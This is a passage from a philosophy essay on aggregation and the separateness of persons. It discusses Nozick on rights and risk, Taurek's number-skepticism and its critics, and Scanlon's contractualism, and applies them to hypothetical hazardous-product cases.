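The first part of the formula is the average and the second is a penalty for inequality. When the first person is better off, the formula simplifies to ¼*w*₁ + ¾*w*₂, so a gain or loss to the worse-off person counts three times as much as the same gain or loss to the other person. Equal shares of 5 have a value of 5, while shares of 10 and 0 have a value of 2.5.

If an analyst gave the workers' losses in CONCENTRATED the same threefold weight, the forty deaths would count as $1.2 billion instead of $400 million. That exceeds the $1 billion in gains, so the product would fail. But it would pass again if it had more than twelve million users and the same number of deaths.

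Steuwer's family example shows that separateness does not always favour the person who bears the loss. A child has a painful disability, and treatment means moving to the city, away from friends and the countryside. If she is an only child, her parents should ask whether the treatment would help her more than the move would harm her. If the move would instead harm her healthy sister, Steuwer thinks the parents may plausibly go even if the sister loses somewhat more than the disabled child gains. Conflicts between two people call for a different rule from conflicts within one life, but here that rule allows a loss that adding up gains and losses would forbid.

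Parfit argues against the view that small gains never add up, and Chappell and Meissner develop his argument. Suppose we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people one extra minute each. If we applied this rule once for each member of a community of just over a million people, everyone would gain a year. If we had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have gained about two years, because a year has about half a million minutes.

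That shows the rule is a bad standing policy, but it is harder to say whether it is also bad for a single choice. Chappell and Meissner argue that it must be, because each choice's value is independent of the others and so equals the average for the series. But someone who denies that gains to different people can be added up has no reason to accept that the value of the series is a sum. She can also reply, on the compensation reading, that each person gives up one year and gets two over the whole series, so her own gain makes up for her loss, whereas in a single round one person gives up a year and gets nothing.

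Chappell goes further in the 2025 essay *Separate people have independent value*, claiming that only those who aggregate fully respect the separateness of persons. On this view, if five people are tortured to death, each of their fates matters independently, so the outcome is five times as bad as the torture of one. This is persuasive where the harms are equal, but it does not show that enough small conveniences amount to a death. One can care about every user separately and still think that none of them has a reason as serious as the worker's.

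Fischer (2024), in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, argues that existing readings of the separateness objection are too easy for consequentialists to answer, because they can change the part of the theory under attack and keep the rest. She looks for the fault in how consequentialists determine what to do. Hirose doubts that aggregation has such a fault. He notes that Harsanyi's chooser asks what each person would prefer if she did not know who she was, which takes each person's point of view seriously and still leads to an average.

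Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, seems right that separateness raises the question of how to weigh people's interests but does not answer it. The modest version of the point about compensation is all that remains of Rawls's objection. A person has a reason to accept a loss in her own life if she will get a larger gain. If the gain goes to others, that reason is missing, and anyone defending the loss must give another, such as the loser's consent, a fair system from which she also benefits, or the much greater need of those who gain.

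The defender can still tell each user in SPREAD that the product is worth the risk to her, but however large the surplus, he cannot tell the workers in CONCENTRATED the same unless someone actually pays them enough for their risk.

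## Nozick's objection: rights, risk and compensation

Robert Nozick, like Rawls, argued from the fact that a society is not a person, but he drew a stricter conclusion. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he held that individuals have rights that nobody may violate for the general good. A legitimate state, in his view, does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. These rights seem to forbid any product that kills people who never agreed to the risk. Nozick saw that this was a difficulty, since nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk. He discussed it in a long chapter but did not claim to have solved it.

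### Rights as limits on action

Nozick treats rights as side constraints, his term for limits on how we may treat people, whatever good would come of crossing them. He contrasts this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which still aims at the best total but counts violations of rights, and so tries to minimise them. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning its way through part of a town, and would stop if the authorities punished a man they know to be innocent. A utilitarianism of rights requires them to punish him, because that would minimise violations. If rights are side constraints, the authorities may not punish him, even though the mob will then commit more violations than they would have.

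Nozick's reason is the separateness of persons. He rejects the idea that some people should bear burdens because others gain more, arguing that there is "no social entity with a good that undergoes some sacrifice for its own ...". There are only individual people, and sacrificing one of them for the rest uses that person to benefit the others. The person sacrificed has only one life and gets nothing in it that makes up for the sacrifice.

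Parfit's reply, that a loss may be outweighed without being compensated, is a problem for this argument too. But Nozick also makes a point about what it is to use something. Suppose a friend lends you a tool on condition that you never use it in a certain way unless the gain is above a fixed amount. The condition limits you, but the thing is still a tool. Someone who prices a death at $10 million treats the workers in CONCENTRATED in much the same way, since he may expose them only if the gain is large enough.

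Nozick leaves open whether the limits hold whatever happens. In a footnote he asks whether people may cross them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. This leaves a gap for anyone applying his view to very large stakes. It also fits badly with his remark about tools, because a person whom others may sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe resembles a tool that they may use only under very strict conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* lists the robustness of his rights among the main topics that the book leaves for discussion.

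It is also unclear whether hazardous products involve using their victims at all. A driver who hits a pedestrian gains nothing from the pedestrian's presence. Nozick offers a reply in another footnote, where he rejects treating damage done as a side effect differently from the use of something as a resource. A place to dump unwanted effects is a resource too, he says, and people can put a price on it. He counts lungs among the places where polluters dump their effects, so on this reasoning a factory that fills its workers' lungs with dust is using them.

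### Why Rawls and Nozick part company

Rawls's difference principle allows a state to tax the rich to improve the position of the worst off. Nozick rejected such redistribution. In the conception of rights he describes, forcing you to contribute to somebody else's welfare violates your rights, but failing to give people things they badly need does not violate theirs.

In *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory*, Zwolinski (2008) asks why Rawls and Nozick reach such different conclusions when both start from the separateness of persons. He traces the difference to what each thinks is morally important about being a person. Rawls stresses that people have their own aims and need certain basic goods to pursue them, so a society must be able to justify its arrangements to those who have least. Nozick stresses that each person has her own life to lead, and that others may not take charge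 of it for their own ends. Zwolinski concludes that respect for separateness suits Nozick's theory better than Rawls's.

This point has some force. If the complaint against aggregation is that one person bears a loss for the sake of others, then a taxpayer can make it too, not just a worker. But a follower of Rawls can reply that a society's rules determine what each person is entitled to keep, so a fair tax does not take away anything that was already hers.

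Nozick called his argument from separateness to a ban on aggression only "a promising sketch". He thought that any idea strong enough to justify side constraints would also forbid aggression, but he allowed that a critic might find another explanation for side constraints, or deny that aggression conflicts with separateness. He also admitted that arguments against maximising do not prove that side constraints are right, because moral theories may have other structures that nobody has yet worked out. Mack (2024), in *Nozick on the Separateness of Persons*, sets out to refine the argument.

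Rawls and Nozick would disagree about who has a complaint when a company exposes people to danger. Rawls would ask whether the dangers keep falling on people with the poorest prospects, and Nozick would ask whether the company exposed anyone without her agreement. On Nozick's view, a well-paid engineer whom the company never told about the danger has as strong a complaint as a poor labourer in the same position.

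### How small a risk violates a right?

Poisoning someone violates her rights. Nozick asks how small the risk of poisoning her must be before imposing it no longer violates them, and he finds it hard to imagine how the natural-rights tradition, to which he belongs, could give a principled answer.

One suggestion is that an act violates someone's rights when its expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, reaches some fixed value. Nozick points out that in this tradition even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the threshold for risk could hardly be higher than a penny's worth of expected harm. If a death counts as a $10 million loss, any act that gave someone a one-in-a-billion chance of dying would reach that threshold, which would rule out many ordinary activities.

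Looking at acts one at a time also misses their combined effect. One product with the risk in SPREAD gives each person a 1 in 250,000 chance of dying in a year, which may worry nobody, but a hundred such products give each person a chance of about 1 in 2,500. Nozick thinks it would be too strict to ban them all, since some could continue without ill effect. But choosing between them requires a central body to judge which are worthwhile. People might decide that mining and railways are valuable enough to allow, but forbid a game of compulsory Russian roulette that is no more dangerous to a passer-by.

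Most people would agree about the railways and the game. But the comparison depends on how valuable each activity is, and side constraints were meant to hold however much good violating them would do. Nozick sees part of the problem. The people he is reasoning about live without a government, so they have no institution entitled to decide which activities are valuable enough to allow.

### Fear, and payment after the event

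Instead of drawing a line by probability, Nozick considers three rules that people might apply to a risky act:

1. Ban it and punish anyone who does it, even if they pay for the harm or no harm follows.
2. Permit it if the person who does it compensates those who are actually harmed.
3. Permit it if the person who does it compensates everyone at risk, whether or not harm follows.

Nozick defines full compensation as whatever leaves the victim no worse off than she would have been if the act had never happened. If that were always enough, anyone would be allowed to break your arm as long as they compensated you. Nozick objects that people fear some things even when they know they will be fully compensated. A man who hears that somebody slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think it a good bargain. But he would spend a miserable month if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm",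 and promised him $2,000 if he did. Most people frightened by such a system will never be attacked, so nobody will compensate them for their fear. Everybody therefore has an interest in banning assault outright. A warning that someone may borrow your car and fully compensate you causes no comparable dread.

Fairness is another reason for requiring consent beforehand. Someone who takes what he wants and then pays only full compensation keeps the whole gain from the exchange, though the owner could have bargained for a share of it. Nozick therefore allows people to act first and pay later only where getting consent beforehand is impossible or very costly. Even then, he does not allow it for marginal gains or where the act would spread fear.

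Fear is a weak basis for rights against risk, because it depends on what people know. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, notes that people are often unaware of a risk or untroubled by it, and that we would also need a test of when fear is reasonable. If fear were the only basis, a company that hid a danger from its workers would do less wrong than one that warned them. Nozick raises similar doubts. He asks whether someone who imposes a risk could hand out tranquillisers, and he suspects that people who grew up amid random violence might learn to tolerate it. A research project at Stockholm University proposes that the strength of a person's right against a risk should vary with her attitude to risk, because that attitude is evidence of how much she values what the right protects. People who got used to danger because they had no choice would then have weaker rights, which seems wrong.

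### Who must pay when a risky act is banned

Bans also impose losses. Nozick's example is a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. A particular person with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but in a society that depends on cars the ban seriously disadvantages him, and taxis cost money. Nozick's Principle of Compensation requires those who gain security from such a ban to compensate him for that disadvantage. If they would gain less from the ban than he would lose, they will not be willing to pay enough, and Nozick thinks there should then be no ban.

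The principle does not entitle everyone who loses money to compensation. Nozick says that residents who stop a factory from using a dangerous process owe its owner nothing if he has other profitable ways to run it. He is worse off than he would have been, but not disadvantaged compared with the normal situation. By the same test, a manufacturer who had to withdraw the product in CONCENTRATED could not usually claim for lost profits. The product's users could claim only if it was something like a car, which people can hardly do without, and other people still had one.

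Nozick needed this principle for his theory of the state. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he argued that people who enforce their own rights impose great risks on others, including open conflict and the fear of it. On his view, the dominant protection agency may therefore stop them but must compensate them. Rabinowitz's *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (1978) calls Nozick's account of when people may use force to stop risky acts "radically mistaken". Warren's *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that the attempt fails at every step. Even if Nozick's theory of the state fails, the question of what people owe to those they put at risk remains.

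### The paralysis problem

If every risk of violating a right is itself a violation, nobody may drive, light a fire or run a railway without the consent of everyone nearby. Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012) call this the "problem of paralysis" in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, their survey of the philosophical literature on risk. They observe that virtually all activity imposes some risk on others, so people cannot practically have a right against all exposure to risk. The obvious alternative is to judge exposure by its total benefits and harms, which brings back the net-benefit defence.

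Nozick discusses a solution from the legal scholar Charles Fried (not Barbara Fried, whose work on aggregation came up earlier). Fried suggested that people would agree to a system in which everyone may impose "normal" risks of death on everyone else, each person granting this freedom in exchange for the same freedom. Nozick thinks it would be fairer to pay people for each risk they bear, but that the cost of working out and making all the payments would be enormous. He also notes that children who die from these risks lose under Fried's scheme, because they never got to impose any risks on others, and it does not help them that every adult was once a child. CONCENTRATED also lacks this reciprocity, because the workers bear a 4% risk and the users impose it without bearing anything like it in return.

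Steigleder replies that each person has a right not to face risks of serious harm from others without sufficient reason, and also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. Anyone who imposes a risk needs a sufficient reason if generally permitting such risks would do too much damage to people's well-being, but people may normally impose risks if a general ban on them would take away too much freedom. Everyday driving looks like a risk people may normally impose, and a 4% annual chance of death does not. The distinction explains why a right against risk need not forbid all risky acts, though people will disagree about how to classify hard cases. Other writers reduce the strength of each person's claim in proportion to the probability of harm.

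Compensation is the most popular compromise. Endörfer argues that banning highly beneficial risky activities would be extremely costly and is intuitively implausible, and that requiring payment for the harm they cause can be a large part of a middle course. Compensation works well for broken windows and many injuries, but less well for deaths. Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* explores a limit based on whether a harm can be repaired. In one version, it is wrong to risk a harm that is repairable in principle but too extensive for people to realistically repair. Such a rule is attractive for very large hazards, but if it also forbade every risk of an irreparable loss, it would forbid driving, and the paralysis problem would return.

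In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) find a version of the problem that does not depend on everyday risks to bystanders. Many ordinary acts have major long-term consequences that nobody can foresee. If there are strict limits on doing harm, they argue, we should try to do as little as possible, which is absurd. They think the most promising response is to accept a demanding duty to help others, with a focus on the long term. Nozick could try to narrow the problem, because he mostly considers acts that the agent knows will or might well cross somebody's boundary. That would exclude many remote effects, but not a product whose maker expects forty deaths a year.

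### Paying people for a risk of death

Nozick accepts something like a benefit-cost test for pollution, but he thinks those who benefit should actually compensate those who lose, which officials do not require. If air passengers gain more from a noisy service than its neighbours lose, the service may continue, but those who benefit should, for instance, pay for soundproofing and for the fall in the value of the neighbours' homes.

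In SPREAD, the users face the risk themselves. If they know about it and still buy the product, they have consented, and on Nozick's view consent removes the objection. The consent must be informed, because he holds that someone is still being used as a means if she would have refused had she known how others would use her, even if she was content with what she got. If the same risk instead fell on ten million bystanders, the company would owe each of them $40, or $400 million altogether, at $10 million per death. Nobody would go to court for $40. Nozick recognises this problem when he discusses pollution that costs each American 20 cents, and he suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public.

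The workers in CONCENTRATED are a thousand identifiable people whom the company can easily ask, so it has no excuse for exposing them first and paying later. At the example's price, each worker would get $400,000 for a year's risk. The total of $400 million comes to $40 per user, which leaves each user with a gain of $60. Workers could reasonably ask for more, since the price comes from studies of much smaller risks, and users could pay up to $1 million per worker before using up their whole gain. A worker may also refuse at any price, and then the company may not expose her, however large the surplus. Under a net-benefit defence, her refusal would make no difference.

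No later payment could replace her consent, because full compensation must leave the victim no worse off, and no payment can do that for someone who is dead. A rule that permits risky acts only if the victims are fully compensated would therefore, in effect, forbid those that kill. Nozick considers payments to the victim's estate. These would be of little use to the victim, but he notes that a living person could sell the right to such a payment. If the payment for each death were $10 million, a company buying these rights would pay up to $400,000 to a worker in CONCENTRATED and up to $40 to a person with the risk in SPREAD. Nozick says this scheme would not fully compensate anyone who died, though each person might find it reasonably satisfactory beforehand.

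A worker who is paid in advance gets the money while she is alive and can weigh it against the risk in her own life. Critics can no longer accuse the company of giving her a loss and somebody else the gain. About forty workers will still lose far more than they received, but any complaint they have must be about the terms on which they agreed.

How good those terms were may depend on facts that nobody knew. Steigleder reports an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry about a toxin that makes roughly a quarter of exposed men ill. Perry holds that the percentage describes only the group. Each man either has the traits that let the toxin harm him or lacks them, so Perry denies that each runs a 25% risk. If the deaths in CONCENTRATED work like this, forty workers are certain to die and 960 are in no danger, although nobody can tell which are which. All of them might accept $400,000 on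 the evidence they have. If a test then identified the forty, hardly any of them would still accept, and the company would owe the other 960 nothing, because they were never in danger.

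## Taurek's question: should the numbers count?

Nozick's rights protect the workers in CONCENTRATED from a company that exposes them to danger without asking. But they give little guidance to a rescuer who finds people already in danger and cannot reach them all. Even people who reject the net-benefit defence usually think this rescuer should save the larger group, other things being equal. John Taurek (1977) disagreed in *Should the Numbers Count?*, concluding that the number of people on each side should not affect the choice.

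### One drug and six patients

Taurek took his main case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. You own a supply of a drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. You have no special duty to any of them. Taurek argues against the common view that you should save the five because five deaths are worse than one.

1. Suppose that the drug belongs to David. He may use it to save himself, and he wrongs none of the five by doing so. None of them has a claim on his drug, so the five together have no claim on it either.
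2. What David may do for himself, another person with no special duties to the others may do for him. So if the drug is yours, you may give it to David.
3. You therefore have no duty to save the five.
4. If you care equally about all six, you can give each of them the same chance by tossing a coin. Heads, the five get the drug. Tails, David gets it.

Critics attack the second step most. *Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of university teaching notes, defends it by comparing you to an accomplice. If David does nothing wrong when he drinks his own drug, he does nothing wrong when he drinks it with your help, so you do nothing wrong by helping him.

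Taurek has another argument, aimed at people who think you may favour someone you know. Suppose you know and like David, and the five are strangers. If you may give him the drug for that reason, he says, you never had a duty to save the five, because a real duty to save five lives would not give way just because you like someone else. An army doctor with just enough of the drug for five of his soldiers, for example, would not be allowed to give it to a foreign friend instead.

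Both arguments depend on Taurek's view of what makes an outcome worse. If David is told that five deaths are worse than his own, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and each of the five can say the same about theirs. Taurek finds no further sense of "worse" that David would have to accept. Taurek reasons differently about objects. If a fire threatened six objects that he valued equally, he would rescue five from one room rather than one from another, because the five together are worth more to him. A person's death matters to him chiefly because of what that person loses, and nobody loses more because four others die too.

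Taurek treats pain the same way. If you could spare a stranger a minor headache by suffering something much worse, the stranger could give you no good reason to do it. Adding more strangers with headaches doesn't help, since none of them has a good reason either, and many minor headaches don't give anyone a migraine. Someone who accepts this can reject the first step in Norcross's chain from a death to many headaches, the claim that some number of mutilations is worse than one death.

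Taurek rejects adding up different people's losses but offers no firm rule in its place. He calls it natural to compare what one person stands to lose with what any other single person stands to lose, but denies that he is arguing for a duty to spare whoever would lose most. He thinks you may save one stranger's arm rather than another's life, because the first stranger could permissibly choose to keep his own arm. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) suggests that discomfort with some of the less natural implications of one-by-one comparison may explain why he did not endorse it.

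He is also tentative about the coin toss, introducing it with "perhaps" and describing it as what he would do in many such cases. But he would still toss the coin if there were fifty people on one side. Sanders tests this with ten billion people on one side and one astronaut on the other. A coin toss would then give nearly everyone alive an even chance of death, which very few people could accept.

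### The Coast Guard captain

Taurek considers a case that seems to count against his view almost as strongly. A volcano threatens an island, with a large crowd waiting at the north end and a handful of people at the south. The captain of the only rescue ship, who is halfway between them, tosses a coin and sails south. Taurek accepts that the captain may well have had a duty to go north, but he denies that the reason for this duty is that more deaths would be worse.

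The ship does not belong to the captain, and the islanders have equal claims on it, so he must follow a policy that all of them could have accepted beforehand. Suppose that a hundred people buy the ship without knowing where they will be when the volcano erupts, and ninety of them turn out to be in the north. Beforehand, each had a 90% chance of rescue under a policy of saving the larger group and a 50% chance under a policy of tossing a coin. Each therefore had a reason of her own to prefer saving the larger group. The captain can point this out to those he leaves behind without telling them that their lives count for less.

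The justification fails if the islanders know where they will be. If most of them live in the north, the southerners can see that the same payment buys them less protection. Taurek thinks they could reasonably hold out for equal chances, lower payments or some other benefit. If the northerners answered that it would be better for more people to survive, he would call this sophistry, and he thinks it would be less hypocritical to force the southerners to comply. In a note he considers the reply that southerners might gain from other public projects, as in Edgeworth's argument that gains and losses even out over time, but he finds no clear line of argument there.

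The users in SPREAD resemble islanders who do not know where they will be. Nobody knows which forty will die, and each user has an expected net gain of $60, so each has her own reason to accept the product. Its defender does not need to appeal to the $600 million. The workers in CONCENTRATED are like the southerners, because they know beforehand that the danger will fall on them. Harsanyi would ask the workers to imagine that they might have been users, whereas Taurek's policy relies on people's actual ignorance.

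It is harder to say when people must have reason to agree to a policy. Before anyone settled on the island, future southerners might not have known where they would live either, and the policy of saving the larger group would then have suited them too. Taurek asks what people would accept when they buy the ship, which seems natural because that is when they pay. Still, a defender of CONCENTRATED could claim that the workers had reason to agree at an earlier date, before they had their jobs.

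### Parfit's replies

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejects the second step of the argument. Most of us think that we may give some priority to ourselves, so David may save himself rather than the five. But this permission to save *oneself* does not extend to a third party who would lose nothing either way. Parfit reads Taurek as also thinking that people may avoid a minor pain of their own rather than relieve a stranger's agony. If third parties shared that permission, you would have no duty to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another stranger's minor pain. Parfit can think of nobody else who accepts this combination of views.

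He answers the argument from friendship in a similar way. If David is a mere acquaintance, we may deny that you can let the five die for his sake. If you love him, saving the five would be a great sacrifice for you, and even a strong duty to strangers can give way to one. David, too, can prefer to survive without thinking that his own death would be the worse outcome, since people can prefer a worse outcome without any moral failing if the better one demands too much of them.

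Parfit also defends the idea of a sum of suffering. Someone might sensibly decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, because she would suffer more in all. If fifty people each have one headache about as bad as hers, there is about as much suffering as in her case. Denying that this sum exists because no single person feels all of it is like denying that any sum exists unless someone feels all of it at a single moment, and then the fifty headaches in one life would not add up either. In a reply to Parfit published in 2021, Taurek still denied that pain can be summed across people.

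Parfit seems right about this, but less follows from it than he needs. People who reject aggregation can agree that fifty headaches involve more suffering than one and still deny that the amount of suffering determines what we should do. Parfit himself sees that the most urgent claims need not correspond to the worst outcomes. We could then save one person from agony rather than any number from slight pains, and still save a million people rather than one when all face the same harm.

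Parfit's best-known reply to Taurek concerns equality. Taurek ends by asking whether saving the larger group can show equal concern for everyone, and Parfit answers that we save more people because everyone's survival matters equally to us: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." The second sentence does not follow from the first alone. A committee that requires unanimity also gives each member one vote, but a larger majority still cannot pass a motion unless it includes everyone. Parfit needs the further claim that equal reasons to save people add up, which Taurek denies.

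### The extra person

Frances Kamm tried to show that a rescuer should save the larger group without adding anybody's claims together. *What We Owe to Many* (Suikkanen 2004) explains her argument with two sinking boats, one carrying A and the other B and C. If C were not there, A and B would have equally strong claims, and the rescuer could save either. If the rescuer still treats the choice as a tie when C is there, C can complain that her presence has made no difference. A's claim balances B's, so C's claim breaks the tie, and the rescuer must go to the second boat. Scanlon later used a version of this argument.

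Critics such as Michael Otsuka object that C's claim defeats A's only in combination with B's, since without B, C would tie with A. Suikkanen thinks this objection fails because B's claim has already balanced A's, and B is rescued only through the luck of sharing C's boat. He takes more seriously the objection that the rescuer could toss a coin. If she goes straight to B and C, A faces certain death, whereas a coin toss gives all three an even chance, so nobody has a complaint as strong as A's would have been.

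A defender of Kamm can answer that the same coin would have been flipped for A and B alone, so C still makes no difference to the procedure. Jens Timmermann's lottery avoids this problem. He would spin a wheel with one equal slot for each person, then save the winner and anyone who can be saved along with the winner. C's presence adds a slot. In the drug case, David has one of the six slots and each of the other five people has her own, so all five survive if any of them wins.

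| Procedure | David's chance of rescue | Chance for each of the five | Expected deaths, one against five | Expected deaths, one against fifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 25.5 |
| Spin the wheel | 1/6 | 5/6 | about 1.7 | about 2 |

The wheel leads to far fewer expected deaths than the coin, and with one person on the smaller side the expected number is always below two. Sanders's astronaut would almost certainly die, but there would be a minute chance that ten billion others died instead. Suikkanen rejects both lotteries because he finds it strongly counterintuitive to do anything except save B and C. Parfit grants that a coin toss gives people something of value but thinks that the lives at stake outweigh it. Tossing a coin between saving one stranger's life and saving another's arm would give the second stranger a chance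 to keep the arm, but most people would still refuse to do it.

### Who is wronged?

Ten years before Taurek, Elizabeth Anscombe discussed Foot's drug case in a short note, "Who is Wronged?" (1967). She too thought that if the drug's owner gives it to the one patient, none of the five can complain of being wronged, since he has not left the drug unused and did not owe it to any of them. Anscombe still allowed that someone could intelligibly save the five because there are more of them, but denied that he must. Taurek went further, holding that someone with no special concern for any of the six has no reason to prefer either side.

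Anscombe's position is easier to defend, since it leaves the rescuer free to do what most people would do. Kamm also answers Anscombe's question directly by naming C as the person wronged. Whether C's complaint succeeds depends on whether a rescuer owes her more than sincere concern. A rescuer who saves A out of love, or because his boat is closer, has not obviously treated C as worthless.

Taurek himself saw a further difficulty with his stronger claim. In his first footnote, the rescuer can help A alone, both A and B, or C alone. If numbers don't count, she has no reason to prefer A alone to C, or A and B to C. Yet she should plainly prefer helping A and B to helping A alone, since helping B too makes nobody worse off. These judgments would contradict one another if having no preference meant rating two options equally. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that we should reject his view because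 it leads to inconsistent choices. Taurek can reply that having no reason to prefer one option does not make the two equal. For example, someone torn between careers in law and medicine may remain torn after the law firm raises its offer slightly.

Philosophers continue to look for a position between Taurek's and the utilitarians'. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Can't Kant Count?*, considers "innumerate" views from a Kantian standpoint and acknowledges that consequentialists can easily explain why we should save more people, since two lives have more expected value than one. A defender of Taurek might instead appeal to the fairness of the outcome. If David gets the drug, one person in six gets the whole benefit, whereas giving it to the others spreads the benefit among five. This favours the larger group without adding up losses, and also explains why tossing a coin may seem reasonable when there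 are 100 people on one side and 101 on the other. But letting all six die would be even more equal, so the defender also needs a concern for each person's survival, and must explain why that concern doesn't grow with the number of people.

### Hazards without totals

On Taurek's view, the maker of a hazardous product cannot justify the forty deaths by pointing to the product's $1 billion of total gains. He would compare one worker's life with one user's $100. When two losses are unequal enough, he says, the person facing the smaller one should prefer to bear it, and a third party should then spare the other person. Most people would think a choice between $100 and a stranger's life is such a case. If so, it makes no difference whether there is one user or ten million.

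Critics of the product cannot appeal to the total number of deaths either. On Taurek's view, forty deaths are not worse than one merely because there are more of them. Suppose a regulator must allow one of two equally useful designs. The first will kill forty workers at one factory, and the second will kill one worker somewhere else. If the workers know which factory they are in, Taurek gives the regulator no reason to choose the second design. This is a serious drawback, because safety agencies could not then rank hazards by how many people they kill. If the workers do not yet know which factory they will join, the captain's policy applies, and each of them has her own reason to want the design that kills one.

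The same holds when a product saves lives. If a vaccine kills 40 people and prevents 400 other deaths, its maker cannot cite the net reduction of 360 deaths as a reason in itself, but she can tell each person who takes it that it improves their own chance of surviving.

In the drug case, however, all six people are already dying, and none of them has a right to your drug. The workers in CONCENTRATED are safe until the company exposes them. Foot contrasted the drug case with killing one person for organs that would save five. *Taurek's Three Arguments* explains the contrast by distinguishing charity, which responds to people's needs, from justice, which respects their rights. On Foot's view, charity favours the five in both cases, but justice forbids killing the one. Taurek also recognises such rights, since he says that the five would be murderers if they attacked David and took his drug.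 So the freedom he gives rescuers to choose whom to save does not let a company choose whom to endanger, even by tossing a coin. If someone asked Anscombe's question about CONCENTRATED, each worker exposed without her agreement could answer that she is wronged.

A regulator decides whether somebody else may endanger the workers. Unlike the drug's owner, she uses powers that she holds on behalf of everyone affected, much as the captain holds the ship. On Taurek's account of the captain, she would need a policy that the workers also had reason to accept. They have no reason to accept a policy of approving whatever produces the largest surplus unless they share in that surplus.

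## Scanlon: justifying a principle to each person

Taurek's captain needs a policy that the people he leaves behind also had reason to accept. The Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon turned a similar demand into a general test of right and wrong. According to his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper he presented at New York University in October 2025, Scanlon says he somewhat regrets naming the theory contractualism, because the name suggests that morality rests on an agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on the reasons individuals have to accept or reject principles. In the same paper he gives up much of what the book argued about aggregation.

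### The test

For Scanlon, a principle states that certain considerations are sufficient reason to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A net-benefit defence of CONCENTRATED relies on the principle that a company may expose people to a high risk of death whenever others gain more in total. To test this principle, we ask what reasons a person in each position would have to object to living under it, and what reasons people in other positions would have to object to the alternatives. A worker can reasonably reject it if her objection is still sufficient after she considers the other people's reasons. The company acts wrongly if someone could reasonably reject every principle that permits the exposure.

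The people in this test know who they are, unlike those behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that they consider one another's interests because they want to be able to justify themselves to each other. This affects what counts as a good objection. Scanlon contrasts his view with Gerald Gaus's, which holds that a rule is justified only if every citizen, judging by her own values, prefers it to having no rule at all. One person who thinks the needy don't deserve help can therefore block a duty to help them on Gaus's view, but not on Scanlon's if the needy have stronger reasons to want the help.

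The book counts only individuals' own reasons for objecting to a principle or its alternatives, which Parfit called the individualist restriction. A worker can object that a principle would lead to her death, but she cannot object on behalf of all forty victims, and a user cannot object on behalf of ten million. Personal reasons include more than well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a principle that distributes burdens by race. Someone burdened by it could object even if a random distribution would leave somebody else with an identical burden, because the racial principle also fails to respect her. But she cannot object simply that the principle permits wrong acts, since the test is supposed to determine which acts are wrong.

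### Jones in the transmitter room

Scanlon's best-known example shows what the restriction rules out. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Electrical equipment has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. His colleagues can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match that has a large audience and an hour left to run. His injury will not get worse if they wait.

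If a hundred million people were watching, and each valued the lost quarter of an hour at just ten cents, the total loss would be $10 million. That is the value placed on preventing a death in the earlier examples, so the loss to a slightly larger audience would outweigh even Jones's life. Under one-by-one comparison, Jones would object to a principle that left him in agony for an hour, while each viewer would object only to missing part of a match. No viewer's objection comes close to his, so the station must interrupt the broadcast however many people are watching.

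Most people probably agree about Jones, but the same reasoning is less attractive in other cases. Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, imagines a disease that kills one in a hundred million people in their mid-teens. Researchers could find a cure if society gave them all the money it now spends on education, the arts and the humanities. A teenager with the disease would lose more than any single pupil, yet most of us would hesitate to close every school and university to save her. Scanlon could reply that a life without schools is a far greater loss than a missed match, and that everyone's education would suffer together. But each person's loss would still be smaller than death, so comparing people's losses one by one still favours saving the teenager.

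### Five against one

The restriction causes more trouble when everyone faces the same loss. Suppose a rising tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each of the five would object to a principle that let her drown, and the sixth has the same objection to a principle that favours the five. None of the five can add that four other people would die too, because that is not something that happens to her. So the objections are equally strong, and contractualism seems unable to require the lifeguard to save the five, which most people think is required.

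Scanlon answered in 1998 with a version of Kamm's argument that the additional person breaks the tie, since otherwise her presence would make no difference. Anscombe thought that a rescuer wrongs nobody by saving the one instead of the larger group, and Munoz-Dardé sets out how she would decide the cases Scanlon considered.

| People the rescuer could save | Scanlon (1998) | Anscombe |
|---|---|---|
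| Nobody | Save no one | Save no one |
| One, with nobody on the other side | Save the one | Save the one |
| One on each side | Save either | Save either |
| Two on one side, one on the other | Save the two | Save either |

Scanlon holds that each change in the situation calls for a different response. Munoz-Dardé replies that we need a new response in the last row only if we already believe that numbers matter. Scanlon does not ask for a different response when the people change sides, because he takes it for granted that location is irrelevant. Anscombe could likewise take it for granted that numbers are irrelevant. She could add that the additional person's life does count, since the rescuer may choose to meet that person's need.

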